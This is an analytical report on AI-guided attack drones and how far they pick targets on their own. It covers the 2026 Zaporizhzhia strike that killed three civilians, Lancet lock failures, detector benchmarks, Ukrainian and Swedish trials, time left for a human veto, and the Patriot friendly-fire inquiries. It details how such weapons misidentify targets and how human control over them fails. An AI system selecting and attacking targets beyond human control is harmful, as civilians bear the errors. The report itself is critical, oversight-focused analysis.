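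If an army and a bakery drive the same model of lorry in the same grey, no software can tell the lorries apart from a camera picture. The label "lorry" is correct for both, but a strike on the bakery's lorry is still a strike on a civilian object. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* tells a fictional story with the same problem. In it, software watching a disused community centre identifies lorries and people loading crates. The software can't identify what is in the crates, but an analyst concludes that they are probably connected with recent attacks.

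A weapon can also correctly identify a military lorry and kill civilians walking past it. A detector that looks only for vehicles ignores people. To protect them, the system would need to recognise people too, and be programmed to break off the attack if any are within range of the explosion. It would also have to detect them early enough to turn away, when each person is only a few pixels in the image. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard, who goes by "Jack", told Euromaidan Press that detection quickly becomes unreliable when a target is that small. Thermal cameras would help, but few armies want to put such expensive parts in a drone that is destroyed when it attacks.

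Even if the software chooses the right target, the drone may not reach it. The Zaporizhzhia drone failed to clear an apartment building and hit a wall, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. Better recognition of propane tanks would not have prevented the crash. Tracking software keeps the target in the middle of the picture, and avoiding a chimney or a power line on the way is a separate task. A navigation error can be worse, because the drone might search the wrong village for a lorry even if its recognition software works correctly. An expert interviewed by UNN warned that if a drone has to fly 200 kilometres by itself, a system error on the way could make it a threat to civilians or friendly forces.

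### The Lancet and the pile of debris

The best-known public example of a failed lock involves the Lancet, an explosive drone made by ZALA, a subsidiary of Russia's Kalashnikov concern. In late 2023, videos of its operators' screens began to show a box around the target and the words "target locked". Footage published in late January 2024 showed a Lancet lock onto an armoured vehicle, swerve at the last minute and hit a pile of debris, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). By mid-February, the box and the words no longer appeared in new videos. The journalist David Hambling concluded that ZALA had released the software too early and withdrawn it. Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, told Breaking Defense that this looked about right but doubted that it could be independently confirmed.

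The swerve was a failure to follow the target. The lock had begun on the vehicle, so the video doesn't show that the software mistook debris for a vehicle during initial recognition. Viewers also can't tell from such videos how much of the steering the software did, because the box may only have highlighted the target for a human pilot.

SOFX reports that later Lancet videos showed the names of vehicle types instead of the general "target lock", which suggests that the software had begun to classify objects. In May 2026, www1.ru's *"Lancet" with AI destroyed Western equipment* described a newer system for guidance and target recognition called IRRA. It listed the vehicles that Lancet crews had destroyed in a selection of videos, including a tank, three other armoured vehicles and a minivan. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War wrote that neither army was using AI drones at scale,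 but AI guidance has spread a great deal since then.

The Lancet's improvement is harder to judge because the evidence still consists of videos chosen by the side that fired, which has no reason to publish a hit on debris. Even videos of hits may mislead. Forbes' *Spiking The Guns* (2024) cites a Ukrainian officer who had seen his gun "destroyed" several times online while it still worked.

### What researchers and soldiers have measured

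In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of publicly available detectors on 3,316 frames of military footage from France and Norway. The frames show tanks, armoured vehicles, cars, vans and people, some partly hidden by trees or rain. Only members of a European defence project have this footage, so none of the detectors could have been trained on it. The researchers work for TNO, a Dutch research organisation, and for partners that include the arms makers Kongsberg and Rheinmetall.

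The team measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rises when a detector finds more of the objects and raises fewer false alarms, across the whole range of thresholds. The best score was 29.3 overall and 27.1 on pictures taken from the air. Small objects seen from the air were the hardest, and no detector reached 10 on them under a stricter version of the measure that also requires the software to draw its boxes more exactly. "Small" means an area of at most 32 by 32 pixels, roughly the size at which a drone sees a distant vehicle while it still has time to choose another.

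These scores probably understate what armies can do, because the detectors had learned from civilian pictures. The authors conclude that training on military images is still crucial. Even extra training on civilian drone pictures raised one detector's score on aerial images from 17.5 to 27.1. Fang and colleagues found that detectors can also recover some of the accuracy they lose in a new place. Their adaptation method improved average precision by 4 to 23 percent over ordinary training on pictures from the old place. Some errors in the TNO test were also trivial, such as when the software drew a box around a tank but left out the gun barrel.

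In another respect, the test was much easier than an area order, where a drone's main task is to tell tanks from cars and vans. The civilian training pictures had no labels for tanks, so the team put all three into one class called "vehicle", and a detector lost no points for confusing a car with a tank. The team acknowledges this limitation and notes that a human would have to assess how threatening the detected vehicle was.

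Reports from the war disagree about how far away the software can recognise targets. CSIS wrote in March 2025 that the range had grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat. Two months later, according to the Institute for the Study of War, a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years said that the cameras on FPV drones couldn't recognise targets at 500 metres and that the software had trouble homing in on moving ones. Better cameras may account for part of the difference. More recently, Euromaidan Press quoted an officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces who said that when soldiers tested drones with AI in battle, the software often missed things a pilot could spot, such as a tank in a field. He expected this to improve. He gave no figure for false alarms.

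### Where the high hit rates come from

The press reports much higher numbers, but most of them measure something other than correct recognition. For example, CSIS's figure of 70 to 80 percent is how often a drone with autonomous navigation engages its target when jamming can no longer stop it.

The TFL-1, a guidance module made by The Fourth Law, scored hits in all of its first ten trial launches, according to UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*. A brigade that then bought 100 modules reported about 50 percent success in its first 20 combat uses. Ten launches are weak evidence, since a weapon that hits three times out of four has about a 6 percent chance of ten hits in a row. Twenty uses are also a small sample, but they took place in combat. Smith (2026), in *Ukrainian Armor and The Fourth Law collaborate on a new EW-resistant drone*,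 reports an April 2026 claim by the makers of another drone with the same module that it was two to four times more effective. Defence Matters notes that no third party has verified the headline figures for the TFL-1 and that nobody has published its rate of false locks.

A person still picks the TFL-1's target, as DroneXL (2026) stresses, so the drone's hit rate measures how well it follows a human choice. The "over 70% direct-hit rate" of the Bumblebee, a drone from a venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, seems to measure the same thing. DroneXL (2026) traces that figure to a sales pamphlet, obtained by a New York Times reporter, which attributes it to terminal guidance.

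The baseline is also uncertain. Small Wars Journal (2026) calls the data on ordinary piloted FPV drones fragmentary, so even an honest claim of a threefold improvement is a comparison with a poorly known figure.

### Recognition compared with unguided fire

A drone whose software errs this often may still kill fewer civilians than the weapon an army would otherwise use. Unguided rockets fired at a depot scatter around their aim point and explode on whatever is there. They can't look for a lorry or hold back if there isn't one. A drone with recognition usually carries a small charge to one object, and its makers can program it to attack nothing below a certain score. It may also take fewer attempts, which would leave fewer drones to go astray. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, says in Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's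 drones* that these systems often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

Human soldiers also make terrible mistakes, especially when they are tired, frightened or working from a poor image. Breaking Defense compares military AI to self-driving cars, which can improve on human drivers without avoiding every accident. On this view, it is unfair to reject a weapon for sometimes hitting a bus if the artillery it replaces hits buses more often.

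This is a serious argument, but it depends on what the weapon replaces. Recognition probably saves lives if the army would otherwise have shelled the whole depot, but it may cause more deaths if the army would have sent a piloted drone, or would not have attacked a street full of traffic at all. The errors also differ, because an unguided shell that misses a lorry often hits bare ground, while a drone that mistakes a van for a lorry steers into the van.

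According to Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă"*, a Romanian summary of the New York Times report on Zaporizhzhia, drones that choose their own targets can hunt them more precisely than a pilot could, but critics expect them to be more likely to confuse civilians with combatants. Both may be true, because a drone can misidentify a vehicle and still hit it precisely.

Better data could decide between these possibilities. The most useful figure would be the number of civilians harmed for each military target destroyed, both for drones with area orders and for the weapons they replace, against similar targets in similar places. The places need to be similar because the surroundings strongly affect the result. In the illustrative example, a drone that attacks the first vehicle it flags hits about three civilian vehicles for every two military lorries in the crowded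 area, and about one for every eight in the quiet one. Comparing drones in open fields with artillery in towns would therefore not show how well the software works.

The records would have to include every launch, not only the hits, and state what was in the area, what the drone struck and how often it broke off. Investigators independent of the maker and the unit would need to check a sample on the ground. Before deployment, testers could remove the drone's explosive, set its threshold as it would be in real use, fly it over ordinary civilian traffic and count how many vehicles it tried to attack. They should do this with no military lorries in the area, so that every attack is a false alarm.

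## Weapons that have chosen within an area: combat use and trials

The public evidence on weapons that pick their own target within an area comes from one forensic investigation, a few interviews and some demonstrations by manufacturers. The New York Times published the fullest account, of the strike in Zaporizhzhia, on 24 August 2026, seven weeks after the deaths.

### The strike of 6 July 2026

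Zaporizhzhia lies 14 kilometres from the front line. On 6 July about six drones approached the city together, according to the region's military governor, the city's air defence commander and an air defence crew on duty. People had sent one of them, a Molniya, to the petrol station, most likely to hit a propane tank. The Molniya is a mass-produced fixed-wing drone that Antena 3, following the newspaper, likens to a toy aeroplane.

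When the drone hit the wall, it exploded near people sheltering below. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). An adviser to President Volodymyr Zelensky had already written on social media that Russia was testing drones that select their own targets, but nobody had reported any deaths from the tests.

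Local air defence officials told the newspaper that Russia's test drones had targeted pumps and propane tanks at petrol stations, as well as military recruitment centres. It is unclear why Russia chose these targets. A recruitment centre is much easier to justify as a military objective than a petrol station. The drones could not report their own results, but Russia often flies reconnaissance drones that can film a strike, and spies in the city may also report the damage.

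### What each piece of evidence supports

Investigators must establish that nobody picked the object before launch or during the flight to conclude that the drone was carrying out an area order. Most of the evidence concerns only the flight.

The drones had cameras but no antenna for a link to an operator, who therefore couldn't have used radio to see the picture and select a target. A fibre-optic cable could have provided the link instead, but investigators would be unlikely to miss its spool. The missing antenna doesn't show that the software chose a target. Antena 3 points out that a drone without an antenna could follow a stored route, using algorithms much like those that have flown airliners for decades.

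The defenders also picked up no radio signals from any of the six drones. This largely repeats the point about the antenna, since a pilot needs the drone to transmit its video, but it is still useful because it concerns the drones that flew that day, while some of the wreckage came from other drones.

Officials also pointed out that the drones came in a group and that Russia launched them in waves, which they associate with its tests of autonomous AI. This is the weakest evidence because armies also launch ordinary drones in groups, although someone testing new software might well send several drones at once to compare them.

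The onboard computer was an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small module for robotics and computer vision. Antena 3 reports the argument that a drone flying a stored route would not need such a chip. The argument holds for a simple autopilot but is weaker for a drone that navigates by camera, because comparing the ground below with stored pictures also takes computing power. A drone could navigate this way to a fixed point without choosing a target.

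Computers from the same Jetson family have been found in weapons with different tasks. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, quotes an analyst who describes the Jetson in another Russian drone, the V2U, as a device for terminal targeting that works like a missile's seeker head. When Ukrainian intelligence found a Jetson in a Geran-2, a long-range attack drone, UNITED24 Media reported only a belief that it might allow target recognition and terminal guidance. A Jetson makes autonomous target selection possible, but it would also suit a drone that attacks a target a human has chosen.

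The module was not encrypted, so the investigators could open the terrain images stored on it. These images let the drone follow landmarks and stay on course, which explains how it could cross the front and find the right part of the city without a pilot. The Nvidia chip could therefore have been there for navigation rather than for choosing a target.

The code is the only direct evidence of what people had decided before launch. Ukrainian officials said it revealed the kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. A drone that only flies to a stored point doesn't need such a list, and without a link to the drone, no pilot could have used the list to mark a target in flight. Together, the code and the missing antenna make a much stronger case that the drone chose its own target than either does alone.

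The planners may still have marked one particular tank on a satellite photograph, with the software recognising tanks only to correct the final aim. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the drone as a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to pursue certain objects, which fits either version. Deciding between them requires knowing what the software did when it detected two tanks, or a pump and no tank, and a list of object types doesn't show that.

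The officials said "most likely" because they inferred from the drone's training that it was heading for a propane tank, without a record of its last seconds. It may have hit the wall before its software had selected a tank. In that case, the drone had an area order but had not yet chosen a target, which is the controversial part of such orders, and the three people died because it flew badly. Either way, nobody chose the wall, and whether anyone is to blame for the deaths doesn't depend only on which software was running.

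### Which drone the evidence came from

Published accounts differ on where the computers came from. The Insider places them in the wreckage of other Russian drones. Tom's Hardware reports that investigators recovered unencrypted modules both from this attack and from intact test drones. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) attributes the unencrypted computer to "the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia", but adds that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people doesn't appear in the newspaper's article. The reporters saw and photographed the modules inside two drones that had failed to explode.

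These accounts may not conflict. About six drones took part, so a module "from the attack" could have come from one that killed nobody, and a computer is more likely to survive in a drone that doesn't explode. Meduza also notes that Ukraine had found similar wreckage, with a camera and a small computer but no antenna, before 6 July. If the readable code came from another drone, it is reasonable to infer that the fatal one had the same software, since it was the same model in the same series of flights. But that inference is less secure in a test campaign, where engineers may change the software from one flight to the next, than it would be for a finished weapon.

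The drone experts, commanders and forensic team behind these findings were all Ukrainian. Outsiders have confirmed part of what they found. The reporters saw the two wrecks, and Nvidia identified its product from their photographs. Readers have only the Ukrainian officials' description of the code. Ukraine gains from publicity about Western chips in Russian weapons, but this accusation isn't very convenient for it, because it has been testing similar drones.

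Meduza and The Insider, two outlets run by Russian journalists in exile, report neither a reply from Moscow nor a later examination of the wreckage by investigators from a third country.

In a widely repeated remark, CSIS analyst Kateryna Bondar said that if the drone in this strike used self-targeting AI, it would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians, according to Antena 3. Tom's Hardware and The Insider drop the condition and report the strike as the first documented case. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) keeps some of the doubt by attributing the claim to what experts "believe", but widens it to any deaths that Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop. Bondar's narrower claim does not cover Ukrainian drones, the deaths of soldiers or undocumented cases.

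Bondar also called the Nvidia module the best evidence that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. The evidence for that programme is very good, and it is very likely that no pilot was guiding the drone on 6 July. The drone's software was probably meant to choose among the objects at the station, but the evidence for this is mainly code that only Ukrainians are known to have read.

### How an American computer reaches Russian drones

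Nvidia told the newspaper the Jetson Orin is a consumer product, which it sells to students, developers and start-ups. It sells the module in many countries but not in Russia, and it acknowledged that resellers offer it widely. According to The Insider, the company also said it can't track each device after the sale.

The module's price makes this easy to believe. iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV* gives it as $249, so a buyer doesn't need a large budget or a government contract to get a few hundred. Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone* reports that Ukrainian intelligence found the V2U's Nvidia processor inside a Chinese-built computer, the Leetop A203. When another manufacturer builds the processor into its own product, Nvidia is at least one more sale away from the final user.

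On 12 August 2026, Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding a Jetson Orin module in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom. The module was marked as made in March 2025, so it reached Russia after Western states had imposed sweeping export restrictions. The Insider cites earlier Reuters reports naming China and Hong Kong as major transshipment points, and a Ukrainian estimate that about 60 percent of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive through China. Both cover components of every kind and don't show how the computers in the Zaporizhzhia drones reached Russia. They suggest that export controls on a cheap, general-purpose computer can raise its price and delay its delivery but are unlikely to keep it out of a drone factory.

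### Russia's tests with the V2U and the Molniya

The V2U is also a fixed-wing drone. Ukrainian air defence experts told the newspaper that Russia began testing self-targeting on it some months before the Molniya's first AI-guided test flights in May 2026. They said some of the V2U tests covered only last-mile targeting.

This may explain why descriptions of the V2U vary so much. According to Defence Blog, the drone, which Russian forces have used near Sumy in north-eastern Ukraine, reportedly identifies and selects targets by image recognition. iHLS says it finds and engages targets independently. An analyst quoted by UNITED24 Media describes its computer as a seeker head for the final approach. All three could be right about different flights, since the same airframe, camera and chip can be used whether people choose the individual object, as in a last-mile test, or only the place and the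 kinds of object, as in a self-targeting test. Counting every V2U flight as an autonomous attack would therefore give too high a total.

The move to the Molniya matters mostly because Russia already mass-produces the drone, so if the tests go well, it can add target selection to large numbers of them. Newsbeast's *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας* cites an analysis by Bondar, who says Russia has systems that recognise vehicles, infrastructure and human activity, but doesn't regard them as fully autonomous at every stage of an operation. Her view fits the Zaporizhzhia strike, in which people had picked the petrol station.

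### Ukraine's tests in Crimea and near Bakhmut

At the end of July 2026, Mykhailo Fedorov, whom Zelensky had dismissed as defence minister that month, told the New York Times that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous AI system in Russian-occupied Crimea in recent months. He said the drones targeted fuel depots and military equipment, and that no civilians died. Meduza also reports no known deaths from these attacks.

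People had evidently set the region and the types of target, and the system selected the targets by itself. This leaves less for the software to determine when the targets are fuel depots, which don't move and appear on satellite pictures, than when they are military equipment, which may stand next to civilian lorries.

The claim that no civilian died is hard to check, because Russia controls the ground and Fedorov was speaking about his own programme. He also has a stake in the technology. In September he announced "Army of Robots", an initiative that aims to replace people on the battlefield (Farrell, 2026, *Ex-defense minister Fedorov announces new 'Army of Robots' initiative*). The tests themselves probably took place, though, because a former minister had little to gain from inventing tests of this kind.

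A Ukrainian test may have killed people before the Zaporizhzhia strike did. Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, a drone manufacturer, told New Scientist about it roughly two years later, and 24 Канал's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів* and HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο* relay his account. During a Ukrainian counter-attack near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, a unit launched ten quadcopters towards the front. They flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to what he called Terminator mode, in which an AI model searched for targets and attacked them. The drones sent back no video, and nobody could recall them. The unit later sent piloted drones to inspect the area, and by Kokhanovskyi's account the targets included a couple of soldiers and a lorry.

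Kokhanovskyi's account is much weaker evidence than the wreckage in Zaporizhzhia. He supplied the technology but didn't supervise the test, and no film shows the drones attacking. The test took place during a counter-attack, so artillery or an ordinary drone could have killed the same soldiers. The story would also be good advertising for his technology, although he stressed that the test was never repeated on a wider scale.

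If the account is true, the area order was far broader than the one in Zaporizhzhia. Kokhanovskyi said that everything the drones found in the zone would die. With a target profile that wide, the software gives civilians in the zone almost no protection, so avoiding civilian deaths depends on whether the people who drew the zone were right that it contained only soldiers. They may well have been right on a stretch of front where both armies are fighting, but the same order over a street in Zaporizhzhia would amount to an order to kill whoever was outside.

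Ukrainian rules don't allow this as a regular practice, according to both outlets. They report that the government effectively forbids the use of AI for the final decision to strike. Danylo Polozhukhno, a major in Ukraine's 21st unmanned systems regiment, said that his side doesn't use drones that select and hit targets without an operator. It is hard to see how the Crimean tests fit with that, unless tests have an exemption or the rules are changing. Kokhanovskyi said that the government was discussing with manufacturers whether to relax them. He now works on automatic interception of Russia's Shahed attack drones, for which a human still has to confirm the attack, and he would very much like to drop that requirement. (An interceptor that hunts unmanned aircraft in the sky is a much easier case, since its intended target has nobody on board.)

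### The Swedish trial of January 2026

In January 2026 the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors tested a drone from its Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition (ALMA) programme at a snow-covered range in Karlskoga, Sweden. Scaleout Systems, a start-up from Uppsala, supplied the onboard software. The drone detected several objects, located them, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive.

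People had set the limits of the mission, and someone pressed a button to start it. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that the drone completed the mission without needing communication, while TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* reports a continuous connection. Both can be true if the link was open but nobody used it. A pilot stood by and could have taken over, which nobody could have done with the drones in Zaporizhzhia or near Bakhmut. The search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission less than 320, so the pilot would have had at most about two minutes to notice a bad choice and stop the attack.

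Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (February 2026) explains how such a drone ranks targets. The test it describes, at Karlskoga, used a different aircraft, and Tom's Hardware treats it as a separate demonstration. The targets were a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle. The software scores every detected object with a weighted formula, using criteria that people can adjust for each mission, and the drone goes after the object with the highest score. The software updates the scores during flight, so if a more valuable vehicle comes into view, the drone can switch to it without asking anyone.

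If the drone loses sight of its target, it flies to the last known position, keeps scanning and resumes the attack once a detection passes a confidence threshold. Scaleout presents this as a strength, but on a busy road the drone could resume its attack on the wrong vehicle, a common risk after a lost lock.

The Swedish trial is the clearest demonstration of selection within an area, because people on the spot knew which objects were there and could see which one the drone chose. But one successful attack on a test range isn't enough to estimate an error rate, and a snowy range presumably has none of the traffic that makes false alarms likely in a town. Most of the detail comes from Scaleout, which sells the software. TechRadar notes that the strike doesn't appear in BAE's own release about the three-day event. The headlines about a NATO drone are misleading. NATO's start-up accelerator gave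 one of Scaleout's projects 100,000 euros, training and access to test sites, but Tom's Hardware reports no official NATO order for the weapon and no use in combat.

### How many drones use AI, and how many choose

AI guidance in general is now common in Ukraine. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons*, Ukrainian units strike with more than 70 systems that use AI and computer vision, and more than 200 companies in the country produce AI-enabled drones. The state's online marketplace for military technology offers 46 AI products, including modules for target recognition and terminal guidance. The ministry wants every drone at the front to have computer vision.

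Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, dates the large-scale use of AI targeting to 2025 for short-range FPV drones and 2026 for fixed-wing middle-strike drones. Ukraine makes millions of FPVs and tens of thousands of middle-strike drones a year. From the spring of 2026, middle-strike drones with AI targeting repeatedly attacked Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* reports that Zelensky said in May that strikes beyond 20 kilometres had quadrupled between February and April, though that count presumably includes drones without AI.

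None of these figures measures how often a drone chooses its own target. The count of 70 systems is of products, and one product may fly thousands of missions while another flies ten. The ministry's description also covers software for other jobs, including navigation by landmarks, which involves no target. In the attack it describes, the drone locks onto a target during its approach and continues towards it if jamming cuts the link. This is an operator-selected lock if a person picked the target, and the ministry insists that a human operator makes the final decision on both the target and the attack.

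It is easy to accept that the operator of an FPV drone makes the final decision, because he usually watches the picture until shortly before impact. This is less clear for middle-strike drones, since Euromaidan Press reports that their onboard systems take over from the operator at a designated square of the map. If the operator approves only that square and the kinds of vehicle to attack there, he makes the last human decision, but the drone chooses which vehicle to attack.

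## What a human can still control before, during and after the flight

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) describe an autonomous weapon as carrying out a general decision that people made in advance and making it specific during the attack. People can limit the general decision before launch, but they can correct the specific one only if they have a working link to the weapon and enough time.

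SIPRI (2020), a peace research institute in Stockholm, studied with the ICRC how people can control such weapons. The study recommends combining limits on the weapon itself, control over its surroundings and supervision during use. According to SIPRI, people directly supervised all autonomous weapons that existed in 2020, but nobody could have used radio to supervise the drones that flew to Zaporizhzhia.

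### Limits set before launch

A crew that sends a drone to search an army depot for fuel lorries can limit the classes of target, for example by excluding cars and buses. This stops the drone from attacking a bus that the software recognises as a bus, but not one that it mistakes for a lorry. It also doesn't protect a civilian fuel lorry. SIPRI is particularly concerned about target profiles that cover vehicles used by both soldiers and civilians, unless the user can reliably keep all the civilian ones out of the area. The crew can also add protected places such as schools and hospitals to a no-strike list, but the list protects only places that somebody has marked on the map, so it doesn't cover an ambulance on the road.

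A boundary keeps the drone from searching for targets in the town next to the depot. It is only as accurate as the drone's navigation. If the drone's estimate of its position is off by 300 metres, the boundary it follows will be 300 metres from where the crew drew it. The boundary also limits only where the drone may attack, so it doesn't make the route there safe, as the crash in Zaporizhzhia showed.

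The crew can set a time window that confines the attack to an hour when a curfew keeps most civilians off the road. This prevents an attack at eight in the morning, when the road is full, but the drone could still attack a doctor who drives through at night. Shorter windows are safer because less can change while the drone searches.

A limit on the number of attacks limits how many times an error can be repeated. If the software mistakes a bakery's vans for army lorries, ten drones may destroy ten vans and kill the civilians inside, while two drones would destroy at most two vans. The limit doesn't make the first attack any more likely to be correct. If the drones can't communicate, the crew also has to limit how many it launches, because no drone has a record of what the others have hit.

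Finally, the crew can set conditions for breaking off, such as a person within 50 metres of the target, two objects that match equally well, or no match by the end of the window. These conditions work only if the software detects what should trigger them, so the rule about people won't protect a mechanic under the lorry if the software can't detect him. Somebody must also decide what the drone does after it breaks off. SIPRI mentions stopping, self-destruction and a return to a specified area, but a small drone may not have the fuel to return, and if it destroys itself, debris still falls to the ground.

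Armies also control the surroundings of some autonomous weapons. They declare exclusion zones at sea and in the air, and put up fences and warning signs on land. An attacker can't fence off a depot behind enemy lines, and the defender may change the depot's appearance. Tom's Hardware reports that defenders in Zaporizhzhia have put up roughly 240 miles of anti-drone netting and propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. The sheeting may protect the propane tanks, and it also means the attackers can no longer predict much about what the drone will do from tests they ran on pictures of bare tanks.

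### How information about the area ages

Every limit depends on what the crew believes about the area. SIPRI points out that conditions can change between programming and launch, and again between launch and the strike.

Suppose a drone flies at 30 metres per second. It reaches a depot 60 kilometres away in 33 minutes and a target 200 kilometres away in an hour and 51 minutes. Suppose also that vehicles stay at the depot for 45 minutes on average and are equally likely to leave at any moment. The share still there after *t* minutes is then e^(−t/45). If the crew has a live picture at launch, about 48 percent of the vehicles it saw are still there when the drone arrives. If the crew relied on a photograph that was already an hour old at launch, about 13 percent are still there. New vehicles that the crew has not seen will have replaced some of those that left.

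Some facts stay true much longer. A propane tank that was at a petrol station last month is probably still there, while a customer's car may stay for five minutes. By the same formula, a car at the pump at launch has about a one in 800 chance of still being there 33 minutes later. The crew can easily know that a petrol station usually has customers at that hour, even though it can't know whose cars will be near the tank. General knowledge like this hardly goes out of date, so a long flight is a poor excuse for not having considered it.

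The crew can reduce the uncertainty by launching closer to the target or keeping a reconnaissance drone over it. But that drone's up-to-date images help only if the crew can still recall the attacking drone.

### The seconds left for a veto

If the link holds, a person can see what the software has recognised and stop the attack. The time available depends on the weapon's speed and how far away it recognises its target. The table shows two illustrative weapons, allowing two seconds in total for the picture to reach the operator and the command to travel back, and six seconds for the operator to understand the picture and decide. The two seconds are at the lower end of the lags that CSIS reported in Ukraine, and the six seconds are an assumption.

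| | Drone | Missile |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 30 m/s | 250 m/s |
| Distance at which it recognises the target | 600 m | 2,000 m |
| Time to impact | 20 s | 8 s |
| Left after transmission | 18 s | 6 s |
| Left after understanding the picture | 12 s | 0 s |
| Left if jamming cuts the link 250 m from the target | about 4 s | none (1 s too late) |

The drone's operator has 12 seconds to spare, minus the time the drone needs to steer clear, while the missile's operator has none, even though the missile recognises its target from more than three times as far away. Jamming near the target takes away most of the drone operator's margin, because the command must arrive before the drone enters the jammed area.

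The margin also shrinks when one person watches several drones. If three of them recognise targets at the same moment and the operator needs six seconds for each picture, the commands arrive after 8, 14 and 20 seconds, the third at the moment of impact.

Recognising the target from further away would give more time but a worse picture. At 1,200 metres the same drone leaves 40 seconds, but the lorry fills only a quarter as many pixels, and both the software and the operator are more likely to mistake it for something else. Unlike a missile in its final dive, a drone able to circle can wait for an answer. Circling uses fuel and exposes the drone to air defences, so armies may not like it, but the option makes the shortage of time partly a design choice for slow drones.

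A veto works only if it reaches the weapon in time. SIPRI notes that the delay between a user's decision and the weapon's response can range from milliseconds to minutes. If the link fails altogether, the weapon does whatever its makers programmed it to do when it loses the signal.

### Approval, veto and no link

Some weapons need a person's approval before they attack. The drone finds a lorry, sends a picture and holds off until someone agrees. If jamming blocks the answer, it doesn't attack, and the army loses the strike. Other weapons attack unless a person vetoes it, so if jamming blocks the operator's "no", the lorry's driver dies. A weapon with no link attacks on its own in every case. (Lecture slides on the Patriot air defence system from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) call the first two arrangements management by consent and management by exception.)

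Jamming cuts the link that an operator needs to veto a strike, and defenders tend to put jammers where the weapon will strike. Makers can program the drone to break off its attack whenever it loses the signal, but then a jammer defeats it, which onboard target selection was supposed to prevent. An army under heavy jamming therefore has a strong reason to choose a drone that attacks even without a signal, even if it would prefer to have a person approve every strike.

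A single setting may determine whether a human makes the decision to fire. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the Patriot, which leaves that decision to its operator in manual mode but fires by itself in "auto-fire" mode.

Requiring approval doesn't guarantee much control either. SIPRI warns that if people merely rubber-stamp the machine's calculation, the system is in effect an autonomous weapon disguised as a remote-controlled one. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told members of the US Congress in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). She argued that the person often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system's recommendation. For example, an operator who sees only a box labelled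 "lorry, 82 percent" can check very little, but watching the whole street for a minute could reveal that the lorry is delivering bread.

During an attack, a person and software share control of the LITAVR, an interceptor drone from the Ukrainian firm F-Drones. Censor.NET's *Defender Media shows video of how terminal guidance system works* describes the sequence. The system highlights a target at up to two kilometres, depending on the weather. The operator checks the target by eye and presses a button marked "Intercept". The drone then steers itself, but the pilot still controls the thrust and can detonate the drone from the remote control.

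The attack begins only if the operator approves it, and the pilot can still affect it afterwards, so this control is more than a veto. At its top speed of 300 km/h, the LITAVR covers two kilometres in 24 seconds. Closing that distance takes a minute if the target is flying away at 180 km/h, and 15 seconds if it is approaching at that speed.

However, LITAVR targets Russian Shahed, Geran and Gerbera drones. These carry no people, although debris can still kill someone on the ground and an interceptor could mistake a crewed aircraft for a drone. Its success is therefore weak evidence of whether a pilot could supervise an attack on vehicles in a busy street.

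### What the Patriot inquiries found about supervision

On 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning from a mission over Iraq when an American Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery fired in self-defence and destroyed the aircraft, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. During the same campaign, a Patriot unit also shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile. Three airmen died in the two incidents.

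In both cases a crew could supervise the machine. The US Army Research Laboratory spent much of the summer and autumn of 2004 studying why supervision had failed. Its researchers read the documents of the official inquiries, interviewed people who knew the system and observed Patriot training. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports the results. US Patriot units made 11 engagements during the campaign, nine against ballistic missiles and two (18 percent) against friendly aircraft.

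Operational tests had shown that the system could misclassify aircraft, but the crews' training did not cover this. The army had taught them routines and a culture of "trusting the system without question", and often put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley calls the result automation bias, an unwarranted reliance on the machine's recommendations. He also warns against putting too much blame on the operators, who in one sense did what the army had trained them to do.

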